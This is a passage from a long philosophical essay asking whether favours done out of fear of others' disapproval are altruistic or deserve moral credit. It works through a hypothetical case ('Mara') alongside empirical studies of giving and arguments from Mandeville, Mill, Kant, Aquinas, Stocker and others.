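There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Yamamoto and Hashimoto had planned for 128 participants, but money and volunteers ran short. They recruited 107 and dropped seven for missing data. Worse, both of their manipulation checks, the questions that test whether an experiment changed what it meant to change, failed. Students who heard about the loss rated their empathic concern at 3.66 out of 7, against 3.77 for those who heard of no loss. Students whose choice was visible reported thinking about their reputation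 no more than the others did (4.13 against 4.14). Yamamoto and Hashimoto suggest that the questionnaire may have missed feelings that still affected behaviour. They may be right, but if hearing of the loss didn't make students more sympathetic, the experiment didn't test what sympathetic people do in secret.

The experiment may have tested fairness in front of a witness. A student who wanted both people to leave with the same total would have given 250 yen to a stranger who had lost nothing, and 450 yen to one who had lost 400. When the choice was visible, 14 of 25 students gave more than half to the stranger who had lost money, and none of 23 gave more than half to the stranger who had lost nothing. When the choice was secret, the figures were 7 of 27 and 2 of 25.

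Losing 400 yen is also a minor misfortune. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* (2016), people who were shown pictures of the suffering person who would receive the money gave away more than 70% of what they had. But in *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* (2019), a standard exercise in taking the other person's perspective had no effect on giving. An experimenter has to arouse concern to test its effects, and written instructions do not reliably arouse it.

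### Paying not to be asked

A person can also avoid disapproval by never receiving the request. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, gave 40 students $10 each to divide with an anonymous recipient. After the students had decided, but before the recipients heard anything, the experimenters offered each student the option of taking $9 and leaving instead. The recipient would then get nothing and never learn there had been money to share.

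A student who cares only about money should turn down the $9 and keep all $10. A student who cares about the recipient should also turn it down, because they can keep $9 and give the recipient the other dollar. But 11 of the 40 students took the $9. Two of them had planned to keep the whole $10, so they gave up a dollar just to keep the recipient from knowing. The other nine had planned to give something. About 27 students had planned a gift, so about a third of them withdrew it once they could do so unnoticed.

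In a second study, Dana and colleagues added a private version in which recipients would never know where any gift had come from, whether or not the student took the exit. Only one student took it. That makes it unlikely that people exited simply to oblige the experimenter or escape a hard choice, since they could have done either in the private version too. Those who exited when it wasn't private were paying to keep a stranger from expecting something of them.

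Most students in Dana and colleagues' study stayed in the game, and the researchers don't conclude that nobody cares about recipients. In *Giving in Dictator Games*, Koch and Normann (2006) found that people gave about as much when recipients didn't know they were in an experiment as they did in an ordinary anonymous game. The recipients in such games are usually other students, who don't particularly need ten dollars, so someone who ignores a fellow student's hope of a windfall might still drive a sick neighbour to hospital.

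Dana and colleagues also describe an older study in which someone appeared to need help. In 1973, Gaertner had a Black caller phone white liberals and conservatives, explain that he had used his last dime on a wrong number, and ask them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it. If they had cared mainly about the stranded driver, they would have wanted to hear what he needed.

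DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) studied this question in 7,668 households near Chicago in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*. Their collectors went door to door for either a well-regarded local children's hospital or an out-of-state charity that few residents knew. One group of households got no warning. A second found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third got a flyer with a box they could tick to decline the visit.

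The flyers made households less likely to open the door, the opposite of what we would expect if people like giving. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that share by about a tenth, and the flyer with the box reduced it by nearly a quarter. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, perhaps because it brought some willing donors to the door while warning off reluctant ones. With the box, the share of households that gave fell from 7% to about 5% for the hospital and from 5% to about 3% for the other charity. Almost all of the lost gifts were $10 or less.

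DellaVigna and colleagues considered less embarrassing explanations. Larger gifts did not fall, though they should have if a flyer made the charity look second-rate. People who wanted to give but disliked talking to collectors could have posted a cheque or donated online, and only one household did. From these results and companion paid surveys, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that refusing a collector face to face felt about as bad as losing $3.80 for the hospital and $1.40 for the unfamiliar charity. They also estimated that half of the donors would rather have avoided the encounter.

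The door-to-door study by DellaVigna and colleagues is the best evidence that pressure drives a lot of ordinary giving outside the laboratory. But it covers only small gifts to whoever knocked, and the same households may have freely given far more to other charities. DellaVigna and colleagues expect similar results from telephone appeals and charity auctions, where refusing is awkward, but less so from letters. Even Batson, who has spent decades defending the existence of altruism, said in a 2009 exchange on the National Humanities Center's website that "much helping is not altruistically motivated".

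People who avoid a request may still be capable of concern, though. In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) put Salvation Army bell-ringers outside one or both main entrances of a supermarket at Christmas. Some rang in silence and others also said "please give". The spoken request raised donations a great deal, but it also led many shoppers to use the other door. Andreoni and colleagues think these shoppers expected a direct appeal to arouse their empathy and lead them to give, when they would rather keep the money. On that account, people avoid the bell-ringer because they are capable of concern. Mara would conclude nearly the opposite if she caught herself doing it.

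Suppose Mara climbs four floors by the back stairs on days when a colleague is collecting for someone's leaving present. When he catches her anyway, she gives him ten pounds and says what a lovely idea it is. She went out of her way to avoid being asked, so she probably doesn't give the money out of love for the person who is leaving. It would be different if she took the back stairs and afterwards left the money in an envelope, because then she would only be avoiding the colleague.

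### Nine out of ten and four out of ten

Mara now tries the secrecy test on herself, looking back over the past two months. She could leave a few neighbours without lifts and see how she feels, but that would be a rotten thing to do for the sake of self-knowledge. She also doesn't want to keep a diary of future requests, because she would know that every refusal was going into it, so none of them would be quite secret.

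Her procedure is simple:

1. List every request or obvious need she can find, before thinking about why she did what she did.
2. Mark whether anyone would have known if she had done nothing.
3. Note who needed the help, how badly, and what it would have cost her.
4. Only then count how often she helped.

Secret refusals are hard to find because nobody reproaches her for them and she has no reason to remember them. She searches her inbox for appeals she never answered. She recalls a poster about a missing cat, and a man struggling with boxes at the far end of a car park who hadn't seen her. She ends up with ten cases where someone would have noticed a refusal and ten where nobody would. She helped in nine of the first ten and four of the second ten.

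If the two sets of requests were otherwise alike, being seen raised Mara's rate of helping from 40% to 90%. She would have done about four of the nine visible favours anyway, and the other five depended on somebody knowing. The same reasoning applied to the students who helped a dissimilar Elaine only when they had to keep watching her. Mara can't identify which five favours these were, so she can't tell whether the lift to the hospital was one of them.

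She may still have done those five favours partly out of concern. Suppose a favour takes 5 units of trouble, and she does it whenever her motives add up to more than that. Her concern for the person is worth 3 and her fear of seeing them displeased is worth 4, which makes 7, so she helps. If nobody will know, only the 3 remains, and she doesn't. She needed both motives to help, because fear alone wouldn't have been enough either. A secret refusal therefore shows that her concern didn't outweigh the trouble by itself, but it doesn't show that she had no concern.

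Chance could also have produced some of the gap. Mara helped with thirteen of the twenty requests. If visibility made no difference and those thirteen were spread at random, nine or more would fall in the visible group about 3% of the time, and a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about 6% of the time. The gap is probably not luck, but twenty requests is a small sample.

A bigger worry is that the two sets of requests were not alike. Batson and colleagues could decide at random who was free to leave, whereas nobody assigned Mara's requests at random. People who ask her for things face to face are mostly friends, and the needs she can ignore in secret mostly belong to strangers. Suppose her list looked like this:

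| | Refusal would be seen | Refusal would be secret |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | helped 9 of 9 | helped 4 of 4 |
| Strangers | helped 0 of 1 | helped 0 of 6 |
| Total | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The totals are the same as before, but here visibility has no effect, because Mara always helps her friends and never helps strangers. That might be a fault, but it isn't fear of disapproval. She made notes in the third step to check for this. She should compare friends with friends, and large needs with large needs, even if that leaves only three or four pairs she trusts.

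When a friend asks for help in person, Mara is exposed to the friend's opinion of her, but she also hears a tired voice and sees a bandaged hand, which she wouldn't in an email about the same injury. If that makes her feel more for the friend, some of the five extra favours may have come from concern.

A refusal does more harm when the other person knows about it. If the neighbour learns that Mara could have driven her and chose not to, she loses the lift and also finds out that Mara didn't think her worth the trouble. So even someone who cared only about the neighbour would have more reason to say yes when the neighbour would know. To separate this concern from fear, Mara needs cases where an onlooker would notice her refusal but the person in need would not. Suppose an appeal for flood victims comes up on her screen while a colleague is looking over her shoulder. The victims will never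 know if she scrolls past it. If she gives only when the colleague is there, she can't explain the difference as a wish to spare the victims' feelings.

### The favours nobody would have missed

Mara takes more comfort in her four secret favours than she should. If she is right that nobody would have known about them, they rule out fear of the people around her as a motive, but they don't show that she acted from concern.

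She may have thought somebody did know. As the encyclopedia entry notes, Fultz's sealed envelopes could not hide anything from an all-knowing God. A student who expected God to punish her for neglecting Janet had the same reason to help in private as in public, so the usual secrecy experiments can't distinguish her from an altruist. Religious belief may well change which motives lead people to help. In *My Brother's Keeper?*, Saslow, Willer and colleagues found that compassion predicted generosity less well among more religious people than among less religious ones. This finding doesn't show whether the more religious gave out of fear, duty, or loyalty to a congregation. Mara doesn't believe in God, so she can rule out this explanation, although some people brought up in strict homes still feel watched long after they stop believing that anyone is watching.

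Guilt is harder for Mara to rule out, because she can feel it anywhere. She can test for it by looking at what she does when she has a good excuse not to help. Batson and Shaw review experiments in which some participants learned that most of the people asked before them had refused. Given that excuse, participants who felt little empathy helped less, while those who felt a lot helped about as often as they would have without it. So Mara can ask whether, on any of the four occasions, she had an excuse she would have accepted herself. She had a bad back on the day she helped the man with the boxes, and she would not have blamed anyone else with one for walking on.

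A person who helps may also be following a rule. Batson calls it principlism when someone's ultimate goal is to uphold a moral principle, and he says there is no clear evidence for or against people having such goals. The encyclopedia entry extends the point to any norm people absorb from their culture, including norms nobody would call moral. Someone who returns a dropped glove because it is the norm will do so even when nobody is watching. According to the entry, defenders of altruism have not even begun to rule out explanations of this kind.

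That is a gap in the case for altruism, but it matters less to Mara, who wants to know whether she was protecting herself. If she helped the man with the boxes because she thinks people ought to help, she wasn't, even if she felt nothing for him. The same is true of a favour she did purely from habit. Of the alternatives to concern, only fear of God and guilt would mean she was protecting herself.

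Cialdini and colleagues have proposed another rival explanation, which they call oneness. In 1997 they reported three studies in which empathy seemed to have no effect on helping once they accounted for how strongly people felt that they and the other person were a "we". They measured this partly by asking people to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Batson and colleagues objected to these methods, ran two new experiments, and found that empathy did affect helping. In any case, a woman who picks two heavily overlapping circles to describe herself and her sister doesn't believe that she is her sister. If Mara helps her oldest friend because the two of them feel like a unit, she is still helping someone else.

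Mara still has to distinguish concern from guilt and from rule-following. She can look at what she did after she tried to help, because trying may be enough to relieve guilt or follow a rule, but not to satisfy concern. She rang the number on the missing-cat poster to report a grey cat behind the bakery, and two days later she went back to check that the poster had come down. She also sent twenty pounds to a stranger's appeal for a wheelchair, but she doesn't know whether he ever got the wheelchair and hadn't wondered until she made her list.

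## Judging past acts done from a self-protective motive

The Dutch doctor Bernard Mandeville argued in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714) that someone who catches a baby about to fall into a fire deserves no credit. He wrote that by saving the child "we only obliged ourselves", because it would have hurt to watch the baby fall and the rescuer acted to prevent this pain.

Mara's list suggests that about five of her nine visible favours depended on somebody knowing about them. If Mandeville is right, she should not count those five as virtuous, and probably not most of the others either.

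One of Mandeville's arguments rests on a very strict idea of virtue. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*, he considered every natural passion selfish, so he thought nobody could act virtuously without some self-denial. By that standard, a father who feeds his children because he loves them is not acting virtuously. Hume accepted much of Mandeville's analysis but thought it was a mistake to keep calling these motives vices if they led to good things.

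Mandeville's better argument is that pity isn't guided by reason or the public interest, so it can do harm as easily as good. He noted that it had corrupted judges. A judge who acquits a guilty man because he can't bear to see him cry is moved by much the same feeling as the rescuer. The rescuer's pity did good because he happened to feel it for a baby near a fire. Mara's dread is unreliable in the same way. It got her neighbour to the hospital, but it also made her tell a friend that his unreadable novel was almost ready.

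### Lincoln and the pigs

Abraham Lincoln supposedly passed Mandeville's judgement on himself. *Psychological Egoism* (Feinberg, 1978) quotes a version of the story in which Lincoln was telling a fellow coach passenger that selfishness lies behind every good deed when they passed a sow making a terrible noise because her piglets were drowning in a bog. Lincoln stopped the coach, ran back and lifted the piglets out. When the passenger asked where the selfishness was in that, Lincoln called it "the very essence of selfishness", because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the sow to worry.

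The story of Lincoln and the stuck pig may well be invented. Feinberg took it from a 1928 textbook by F. C. Sharp, who got it from a newspaper in Springfield, Illinois, and Feinberg acknowledges that it may be apocryphal. An old collection of Lincoln anecdotes on Project Gutenberg names the passenger as Colonel E. D. Baker but gives no source. The historian Harold Holzer told Salon (2023) to take the story "with a grain of salt".

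A contributor to the online discussion *An "out-of-character" moment for Lincoln?* (2014) quotes a different version from a collection by J. B. McClure, who seems to have copied it from Holland's *Life of Abraham Lincoln* (1866). It has a single pig and no coach. Lincoln rides past to spare his new clothes, can't stop thinking about the pig, and turns back after two miles. He first attributes the rescue to pure benevolence, but later decides that he did it to "take a pain out of his mind". In yet another version, which Wayne Whipple reprinted in *The Story-Life of Lincoln* (1908), Lincoln worries that the farmer can't afford to lose the pig and that his children will go without shoes. He rides home muddy and pleased for them.

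So the story is no use as evidence about Lincoln, but it is a good thought experiment, because the motive changes from one version to the next while the rescue and its benefit to the pig stay the same.

Feinberg's reply to Lincoln, a version of Butler's argument, is that saving the pigs could not have given Lincoln peace of mind if he had cared nothing for them. This does not follow, because someone can be desperate for a car alarm to stop without caring about the car. In McClure's version of the story, however, Lincoln was two miles down the road and could no longer hear any squealing. He was bothered by the thought of the pig, and it is hard to see why that would bother a man who was indifferent to pigs. But he might still have gone back only to get rid of the thought.

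Even if he did, one can say that he was right to pull the pigs out, deserves little credit for it, and did the pigs no wrong. These are separate verdicts, and Mara treats them as one when she tells herself that her favours "didn't count".

### Whether she did the right thing

John Stuart Mill would have said that a self-protective motive does not make a past act wrong. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he wrote that "the motive has nothing to do with the morality of the action", though it has much to do with the worth of the agent. In his example, someone who saves a drowning man does right, whether he acts from duty or in hope of a reward.

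The clergyman J. Llewelyn Davies objected that a tyrant might pull his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill replied in a footnote that the tyrant has a different intention as well as a different motive. An intention is what a person means to do, and a motive is the feeling that makes them want to do it. The tyrant means to torture his enemy, and the rescue is only the first step. Mill thought that if a different motive would have led to exactly the same act, the motive makes no difference to whether the act was right.

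On the day of the appointment, Mara intended to get her neighbour to the hospital on time. She would have intended the same if she had acted from love, so on Mill's view she did the right thing. When she spoke to her friend about his novel, she intended him to believe something false about two years of his work. He would have been just as badly misinformed if she had done so purely out of love.

But fear often changes the act. Suppose that on the way to the hospital the neighbour says she won't bother the doctor with her chest pains. Mara thinks this is foolish but says nothing, because she hates contradicting people. A less frightened driver would have spoken up. Mara did something wrong, or at least failed to do something she should have done, and she could have discovered this without knowing her motives. When she goes back over her list, she should look for silences like this one.

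Other philosophers, including Steven Sverdlik in *Motive and Rightness* (2011), think that a motive alone can sometimes make an act wrong. Suppose an employer may choose either of two equally good applicants. If he picks one because he despises the other's race, many people would say that he acted wrongly, although he could have innocently made the same choice by tossing a coin. Mill's position looks weak here. Sverdlik, who partly sides with Mill, argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can explain better than their rivals why motives matter.

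T. M. Scanlon takes a position between the two in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He thinks motives seldom affect whether an act is permissible but often affect its meaning, which is the significance it has for the people involved, given the agent's reasons. A person deciding whether she may do something normally weighs the considerations for and against doing it, and her own motives are not among them. Mara was permitted to drive her neighbour whichever motive she had. But the neighbour might take the lift as a sign that Mara likes her, and would feel differently about it if she knew Mara finds her alarming.

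Scanlon allows exceptions, so he can agree that the employer acted wrongly because of what rejecting someone on grounds of race expresses about that person. Another exception covers people who let others believe they are acting for one reason when they are acting for another. Mara's lift involved no contempt, and the neighbour was counting on a car, not on affection. So even philosophers who think that motives can make an act wrong have little reason to say that Mara's did.

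### What earns credit

The shopkeeper in Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) charges everyone the same price, even a child, because it is good for business. Kant says that the shopkeeper's honesty has no moral worth, because he acts neither from duty nor from any direct liking for his customers. Mara's visible favours look similar if she did them to keep people pleased with her.

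Kant also denies true moral worth to help given out of sympathy, even when the helpers enjoy spreading happiness and have no motive of vanity or self-interest. He calls such help right and amiable, and says it deserves praise and encouragement. He then imagines one of these helpers so overwhelmed by grief that other people's troubles no longer move him. If the man rouses himself to help someone anyway, simply because it is his duty, his act has true moral worth for the first time.

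Mara thinks the discovery took away the credit she would have had for acting out of concern, but on Kant's account, acting out of concern earns no such credit. She may sometimes have kept promises just because she had given her word, and Kant would give her more credit for that than for the kindness she was proud of.

There is a serious argument for that view, though most people find it hard to believe. It resembles Mandeville's argument about the judge. Barbara Herman gave a well-known example in 1981. Late one night, a sympathetic person sees someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum and hurries over to help, but the person with the load is a thief. Sympathy leads to the right act only when the situation happens to suit it, whereas someone who is trying to do what is right has a reason to ask why a person is moving art at that hour.

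In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly objects that Kant's standard excludes people who plainly deserve credit. She discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes what his society taught him, that helping Jim is wrong, and he thinks less of himself for doing it. He can't be acting from duty as he understands it. But he has come to see Jim as a person, and Jim's being a person is much of what makes it right to help him. On Arpaly's account, people deserve credit for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right, even if they don't recognise those reasons as moral. They deserve more credit when the concern behind the act is deeper.

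Julia Markovits reached a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010). She argues that an act has moral worth to the degree that the reasons the agent acts on for their own sake match the reasons that morally justify the act. The lift was justified because the neighbour needed treatment and had no car. If Mara gave it for that reason, she deserves credit, even if she never thought about duty.

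The phrase "for their own sake" matters here. If asked why she drove her neighbour, Mara might sincerely say, "Because she had no other way of getting there." The shopkeeper could say, just as respectably, that he charged the child a fair price because it was fair. In both cases one has to ask why the consideration mattered to them. If Mara noticed that her neighbour had no car only because this made a refusal more likely to cause offence, she was acting to avoid the neighbour's displeasure.

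Another person's displeasure can be a good reason to act. If Mara's friend would be hurt by her missing his wedding, his hurt is a reason to go, and someone who goes to spare him is responding to that reason. In such cases, Mara often goes to spare herself from seeing the hurt. Other people would find it almost impossible to tell the two motives apart, and Mara may find it hard too, but only someone who wants to spare the friend is acting on what makes it right to go.

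Arpaly and Markovits can also answer the example of the art thief. The helper at the museum did not respond to a reason that made helping right, because there wasn't one. When a sympathetic person helps someone who really needs it, the need both moves them and makes the help right, so the helper's success is not just luck. This defence works less well for Mara's dread, which is triggered by people's expressions, because people can look just as put out when refused a favour they didn't need as when refused one they did.

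Huck's example also gives Mara reason to doubt her verdict on herself, since he was sure he was wicked and was wrong. She may have responded to her neighbour's need while believing, then or now, that she was only being a coward.

### When fear and concern would each have been enough

Mara probably had several motives, though the discussion so far has treated her as having one. In the earlier example, neither her concern (3) nor her fear (4) alone outweighed the trouble of a favour (5). But if her concern was 6 and her fear 7 on the day of the appointment, either alone would have got her into the car.

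Kant's verdict stays the same, since neither motive is duty. But his readers have long argued about the parallel case in which a person acts from both duty and inclination. In 1979 Richard Henson suggested two standards Kant might have had in mind. The first is like a medal for bravery, which a soldier earns by winning against the odds. Mara doesn't meet this standard, because her fear and her concern favored the same act, so she had little to overcome. The second is like a report on whether a soldier is fit for service. By this standard, an act has worth if the moral motive was present and would have been enough alone, even if other motives would have been enough too.

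If concern can count as a moral motive, as Arpaly and Markovits think, Mara passes the fitness test for the lift. Herman objected to the test, though. A motive may be strong enough today only because nothing is pulling against it, and it might lose tomorrow. She thought it more important to ask which motive the agent actually acted on, and the two questions can have different answers:

| Why Mara drove | Would concern alone have been enough? | Did she act on it? |
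|---|---|---|
| Concern (6) and fear (7) both moved her | Yes | Yes |
| Concern (3) and fear (4) both moved her | No | Yes |
| Only fear (7) moved her, though she had concern of 6 as well | Yes | No |

The case in the last row is fairly common. The neighbour rings, Mara hears an edge in her voice, and she says yes before she has thought about the hospital. If she had stopped to think, she would have cared enough to go. Under Henson's fitness test, she seems to deserve credit, because the concern was there and would have been enough. Markovits would not give her credit, because the neighbour's need was not a reason she acted on. Markovits's view seems right, because Mara's concern, though to her credit in general, played no part in her agreeing to this lift.

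In the middle row, Henson's test gives Mara no credit, since her concern was too weak to get her out of the house by itself. Markovits can give her some credit, because the neighbour's need was one of her reasons for acting. Markovits also argues against making the worth of an act depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Arpaly can say that Mara deserves less credit than in the top row, because her concern was shallower. This also seems fair. A person who needs an extra motive to act has still done something good if she acted partly out of concern for the person she helped.

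When both motives moved Mara and either would have been enough, then, her fear neither reduces nor adds to the credit she deserves for her concern. That credit stays the same however strong her fear was, because credit is not a fixed sum split between the two motives.

She can't say which row a given favour belongs in. Her list suggests only that she would have done about four of the visible favours without fear of disapproval, and her motive for those might have been guilt or habit rather than concern. Concern may also have played a part in the other five. She can conclude that she deserves some credit, but less than she used to think, and she can stop trying to grade each favour.

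### Partial credit for fear

Fear itself might deserve some credit. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas wrote in the *Summa Theologiae* that one kind does. A person with what he called servile fear obeys God to avoid punishment, as a slave obeys a master. (Servile here doesn't mean undervaluing one's own rights.) A person with filial fear is afraid of offending God or being separated from him, as a child might be with a father they love.

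Aquinas held that servile fear, the fear of being punished for doing wrong, is good, but that it is bad to fear punishment slavishly, as though it were the worst thing that could happen. Someone who loves God can still fear punishment, as long as they care more about God than about being punished. The fear fades as their love grows. It can also be useful at the start by keeping people from doing wrong while they are still learning to care about doing right.

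This fits Mara's case better than Mandeville's all-or-nothing view does. If fear kept her visiting her sick friend for a year, and by the end she looked forward to going, it is ungrateful to call the first visits worthless. Although she made them out of fear, they helped her come to want to go.

Her fear differs from the one Aquinas had in mind, though. He believed that God punishes people only for real wrongs, so fearing God's punishment gives them a reason to avoid only wrongdoing. The people around Mara get annoyed about all sorts of things, wrong or not. Aquinas called it worldly fear when people turn away from God to avoid some loss in this life, and he thought it was always bad. Mara's lie about the novel looks more like that, because she did something wrong to escape a friend's disappointment.

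Mara's fear of guilt is closer to what Aquinas partly approved of. Her guilt at least depends on her beliefs about what is wrong, whoever is watching. So she deserves somewhat more credit for giving to the street collector to avoid feeling guilty all evening than for contributing to a leaving present because a colleague had cornered her. But guilt is only as reliable as the beliefs behind it, and she feels as guilty about refusing an unreasonable request as about breaking a promise.

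### What the sick friend was owed

Even if Mara deserves credit, the people she helped might still have a complaint. Michael Stocker's article *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976) contains the best-known example. You are in hospital, bored and restless during a long recovery, when Smith visits you again. You tell him what a good friend he is. He says he is only doing his duty, and you take this for modesty, but as you talk, it becomes clear that he means it. He came because he thought he ought to, and he would have visited anyone else he felt the same duty towards.

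Stocker thinks something is missing from Smith's visit, and nearly everyone agrees. Smith was right to visit, and on Kant's account he even deserves full credit. But you thought he had come for your sake, and he hadn't. So an act can be right, and by some standards admirable, and still lack something the recipient had reason to want.

Smith acted from duty, but the example works at least as well with fear. Suppose Mara spent every Sunday for two months beside a friend's hospital bed because she feared the friend's sister would notice her absence. The friend got company, clean pyjamas and perhaps a quicker recovery. It would be odd to say the friend also had a right to affection, since nobody can produce affection on demand. If Mara didn't feel much for her, that is sad but doesn't wrong the friend.

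It is different if Mara encouraged her friend to believe that she visited every week out of love. The friend may act on that belief by confiding in Mara, turning down other company for her, or making her a child's guardian. If Mara said "I've missed you" when she hadn't, her friend has some grounds for complaint, and Scanlon treats this kind of pretence as an exception. But the complaint is more about having been misled than about the fear itself.

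And it mostly disappears if Mara had also missed her. Stocker's patient is hurt because he played no part in Smith's reasons for visiting. A friend who wants to see you and is also afraid of your sister has given you what you wanted from the visit. Insisting that a visitor have no other motive demands a purity that hardly any friendship has, and trying to achieve it causes problems of its own.

How much Mara's motive matters to the person she helped depends on their relationship to her. The flood victims who receive her twenty pounds have no interest in why she sent it, and neither does the neighbour who needed a lift. The novelist has the strongest complaint. He asked for her opinion to help him decide what to do with his book, and she gave him a false one, which would be a fair complaint even if they weren't friends. She owes him an honest answer, ideally before he sends the manuscript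 to agents.

Mara does not owe everyone a confession. If she tells her recovering friend that she only came because of the sister, she may well hurt the friend badly, and the main benefit will be that Mara feels less guilty. The confession would be another self-protective act, and it would be less useful than the visits.

### Why a finding about one person can go further than a finding about everyone

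Mara may take some comfort in the thought that nobody else does any better. Plenty of researchers have argued that people usually do the right thing for the wrong reasons, without going so far as to say that all motives are selfish. May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, gives a general reason to doubt arguments of this kind. They need two premises:

1. Much of people's moral behaviour is mainly due to a certain factor.
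2. That factor is morally irrelevant, or otherwise the wrong sort of reason.

May argues that it is hard to establish both at once for a wide range of behaviour. Where researchers have shown that a factor has a large influence, it often turns out to be a reasonable thing to be influenced by. Where the factor is clearly a bad one, its influence often turns out to be small. (He raises a matching dilemma for attempts to discredit moral beliefs.)

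Mood has a large influence on whether people help. Many experiments have found that people in a good mood help more, but most of these experiments involved small optional favours, such as picking up dropped papers. May thinks that whether you feel like helping is a perfectly good consideration when nobody is obliged to help. In emergencies, bystanders often do nothing if others are also doing nothing. According to May, most of them believe that no help is needed. They are mistaken, but whether help is needed is relevant. The order in which someone hears the facts of a case, by contrast, is irrelevant to what is right, and it leaves the great majority of moral decisions unchanged.

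Self-interest is a harder case for May, and the most important one for Mara. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie 2015) describes a series of experiments by Batson and colleagues. Each participant had to divide two tasks between themselves and another person, who would never know how the decision was made. One task was pleasant and came with a chance of winning $30, while the other was dull and had no reward. The experimenters mentioned that most people thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and supplied a coin. About half of the participants flipped it. Of those, 90% ended up with the pleasant task, although a fair coin would have given it to only about half of them. They also rated their choice as more moral than the others rated theirs, at 7.11 against 3.56 on a scale from 1 to 9.

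Batson calls this moral hypocrisy, a wish to appear moral without making the sacrifices morality requires. May replies that wanting to look moral to others is selfish, but wanting to look moral to oneself is itself a concern to be moral, even if temptation has corrupted it. If May is right, much of the apparent self-interest in these experiments is a respectable kind of motive, and the same might be true of Mara's wish to avoid guilt.

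This is too generous. A person who cared about being fair would have looked at the coin and followed the result. When the experimenters hung a mirror in the room, the suspicious run of luck disappeared, which suggests that the flippers had avoided looking too closely at what they were doing. Sie, more cautiously, thinks that people care so much about morality that they deceive themselves about their motives. She doubts that it was even wrong to take the better task, since people don't normally offer strangers an equal share of their luck, and she warns that the groups were often small. The experiments are therefore rather poor evidence that people in general act from bad motives, which is what May needed to show.

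The door-to-door appeals that DellaVigna and colleagues studied raise the same difficulty. Social pressure was common there, but it mostly produced small gifts that nobody was obliged to make. Giving a few dollars to end an awkward conversation is hard to call a moral failing.

Someone who wants to discredit most people's motives must find one influence that is strong across many people and situations, and bad in nearly all of them. Mara is judging only her own motives, so she just needs to show that fear moved her on certain occasions when it was not a good reason for what she did. May accepts that narrower arguments against particular moral beliefs can succeed, and the same should be true of narrower arguments about particular motives.

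Mara still needs both premises, however. Her evidence that fear influenced her is a short list of remembered requests, which is not enough to call the finding well supported. And even if fear moved her every time, it was not always a bad reason. When she lends a colleague her stapler to avoid a sulk, she is entitled to count her own quiet afternoon as a reason, but that was not what mattered when her neighbour needed a doctor.

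## Whether the motive discredits the moral belief

Mara has begun to doubt her principles as well as herself. If she drove her neighbour to the hospital out of fear, perhaps fear also led her to believe that people should help a neighbour who needs a doctor.

### Following a principle and believing it

Suppose an accountant admits to herself that she declares all her income because she is terrified of an audit. This is an unflattering discovery about her motive, but it has no bearing on whether tax evasion is wrong. If she believes it is wrong because other people have to make up the money, that reason is as good as it was before.

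Almost everything Mara has found out, including her relief at the phone call and her list of twenty requests, is evidence about why she does what her principles require, not about why she accepts them. She might help people in serious need out of dread, yet believe she ought to because she once spent a night in casualty with a broken wrist and nobody to call. Someone else might keep his promises because he cares about the people relying on him, though he got his belief in keeping them from a frightening teacher.

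The discovery could still affect her beliefs indirectly, if she has been treating her kindness as evidence of good moral judgment. When she and her brother disagreed about lending their cousin more money, she assumed that she was the one who cared about people, and so probably had a better sense of what they were owed. She can't assume that any more. But her kindness was never much of an argument for lending the money, and she can still consider the reasons that she and her brother gave each other.

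Kant sharply separated motives from moral principles. At the start of the second section of the *Groundwork*, he claims that experience can't supply one certain example of an act done purely from duty. Even when we find no motive except duty strong enough to explain a great sacrifice, secret self-love may have been the real cause. He was willing to grant that most of our actions are correct, but he thought that when we look closely at them we keep finding "the dear self". Yet he held that even if there had never been a sincere friend, everyone would still have a duty to be sincere in friendship, because we know what ought to happen through reason, not by observing what people do.

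He also noticed that philosophers who attributed all human conduct to self-love had not usually doubted morality as a result. They regretted that people were too weak to meet a standard they could recognise. Mara could likewise regret her own weakness without doubting that people should help one another.

Another of Kant's reasons for refusing to base morality on examples was that we have to judge a person by moral principles before we can take them as a model. He thought this was true even of Christ. A good example encourages people by showing that they can do what morality requires, but it can't show that morality requires it. Mara used to be her own example, so she has lost some of that encouragement.

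Many philosophers reject Kant's view that we know moral principles by reason alone. If what Mara ought to do depends on what she cares about, her motives may matter more than Kant allowed. But one can separate motives from principles without accepting his view. Mill, a utilitarian, did so by judging acts on the happiness or suffering they cause.

### When fear produced the belief too

Mara might also have acquired one of her principles through fear. Suppose that when she was six, she refused to fetch her father's glasses and he shouted for an hour. At first she thought only that refusing was dangerous. But a rule is easier to live under if one accepts it than if one merely fears it, and over the years she came to think that refusing was wrong. By the time she was twenty, this seemed as obvious to her as anything she believed.

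In *Debunking and fully apt belief*, Thurow (2018) gives an example of someone challenging a belief by pointing to the motive behind it. Joe tells Jane that she thinks some police officers are innocent of murder only because she is afraid of Black people. He is objecting to how Jane reached her belief, and he offers no evidence that the officers are guilty. If he is right about how she reached it, she should stop relying on the belief even if the officers are innocent.

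Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of such arguments. Applied to Mara, it goes like this:

1. Mara believes that one should never refuse a request because her father shouted when she refused.
2. Fear of shouting does not lead people towards the truth about what they ought to do.
3. So Mara is not justified in believing that one should never refuse a request.

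Kahane calls a process like the one in step 2 "off track", because it doesn't track the truth. The conclusion is only that Mara has no good grounds for her belief, which might still be true.

One might test for an off-track process by asking whether the person would hold the belief even if it were false. Thurow describes an objection to this test. A drunk and hopeless darts player who throws over his shoulder with his back to the board is justified in believing he will miss, although he would believe it just as firmly if he were about to hit the bullseye. The test is also awkward to apply to morality, since it is hard to imagine what would be different if it were false that people should help someone who is bleeding.

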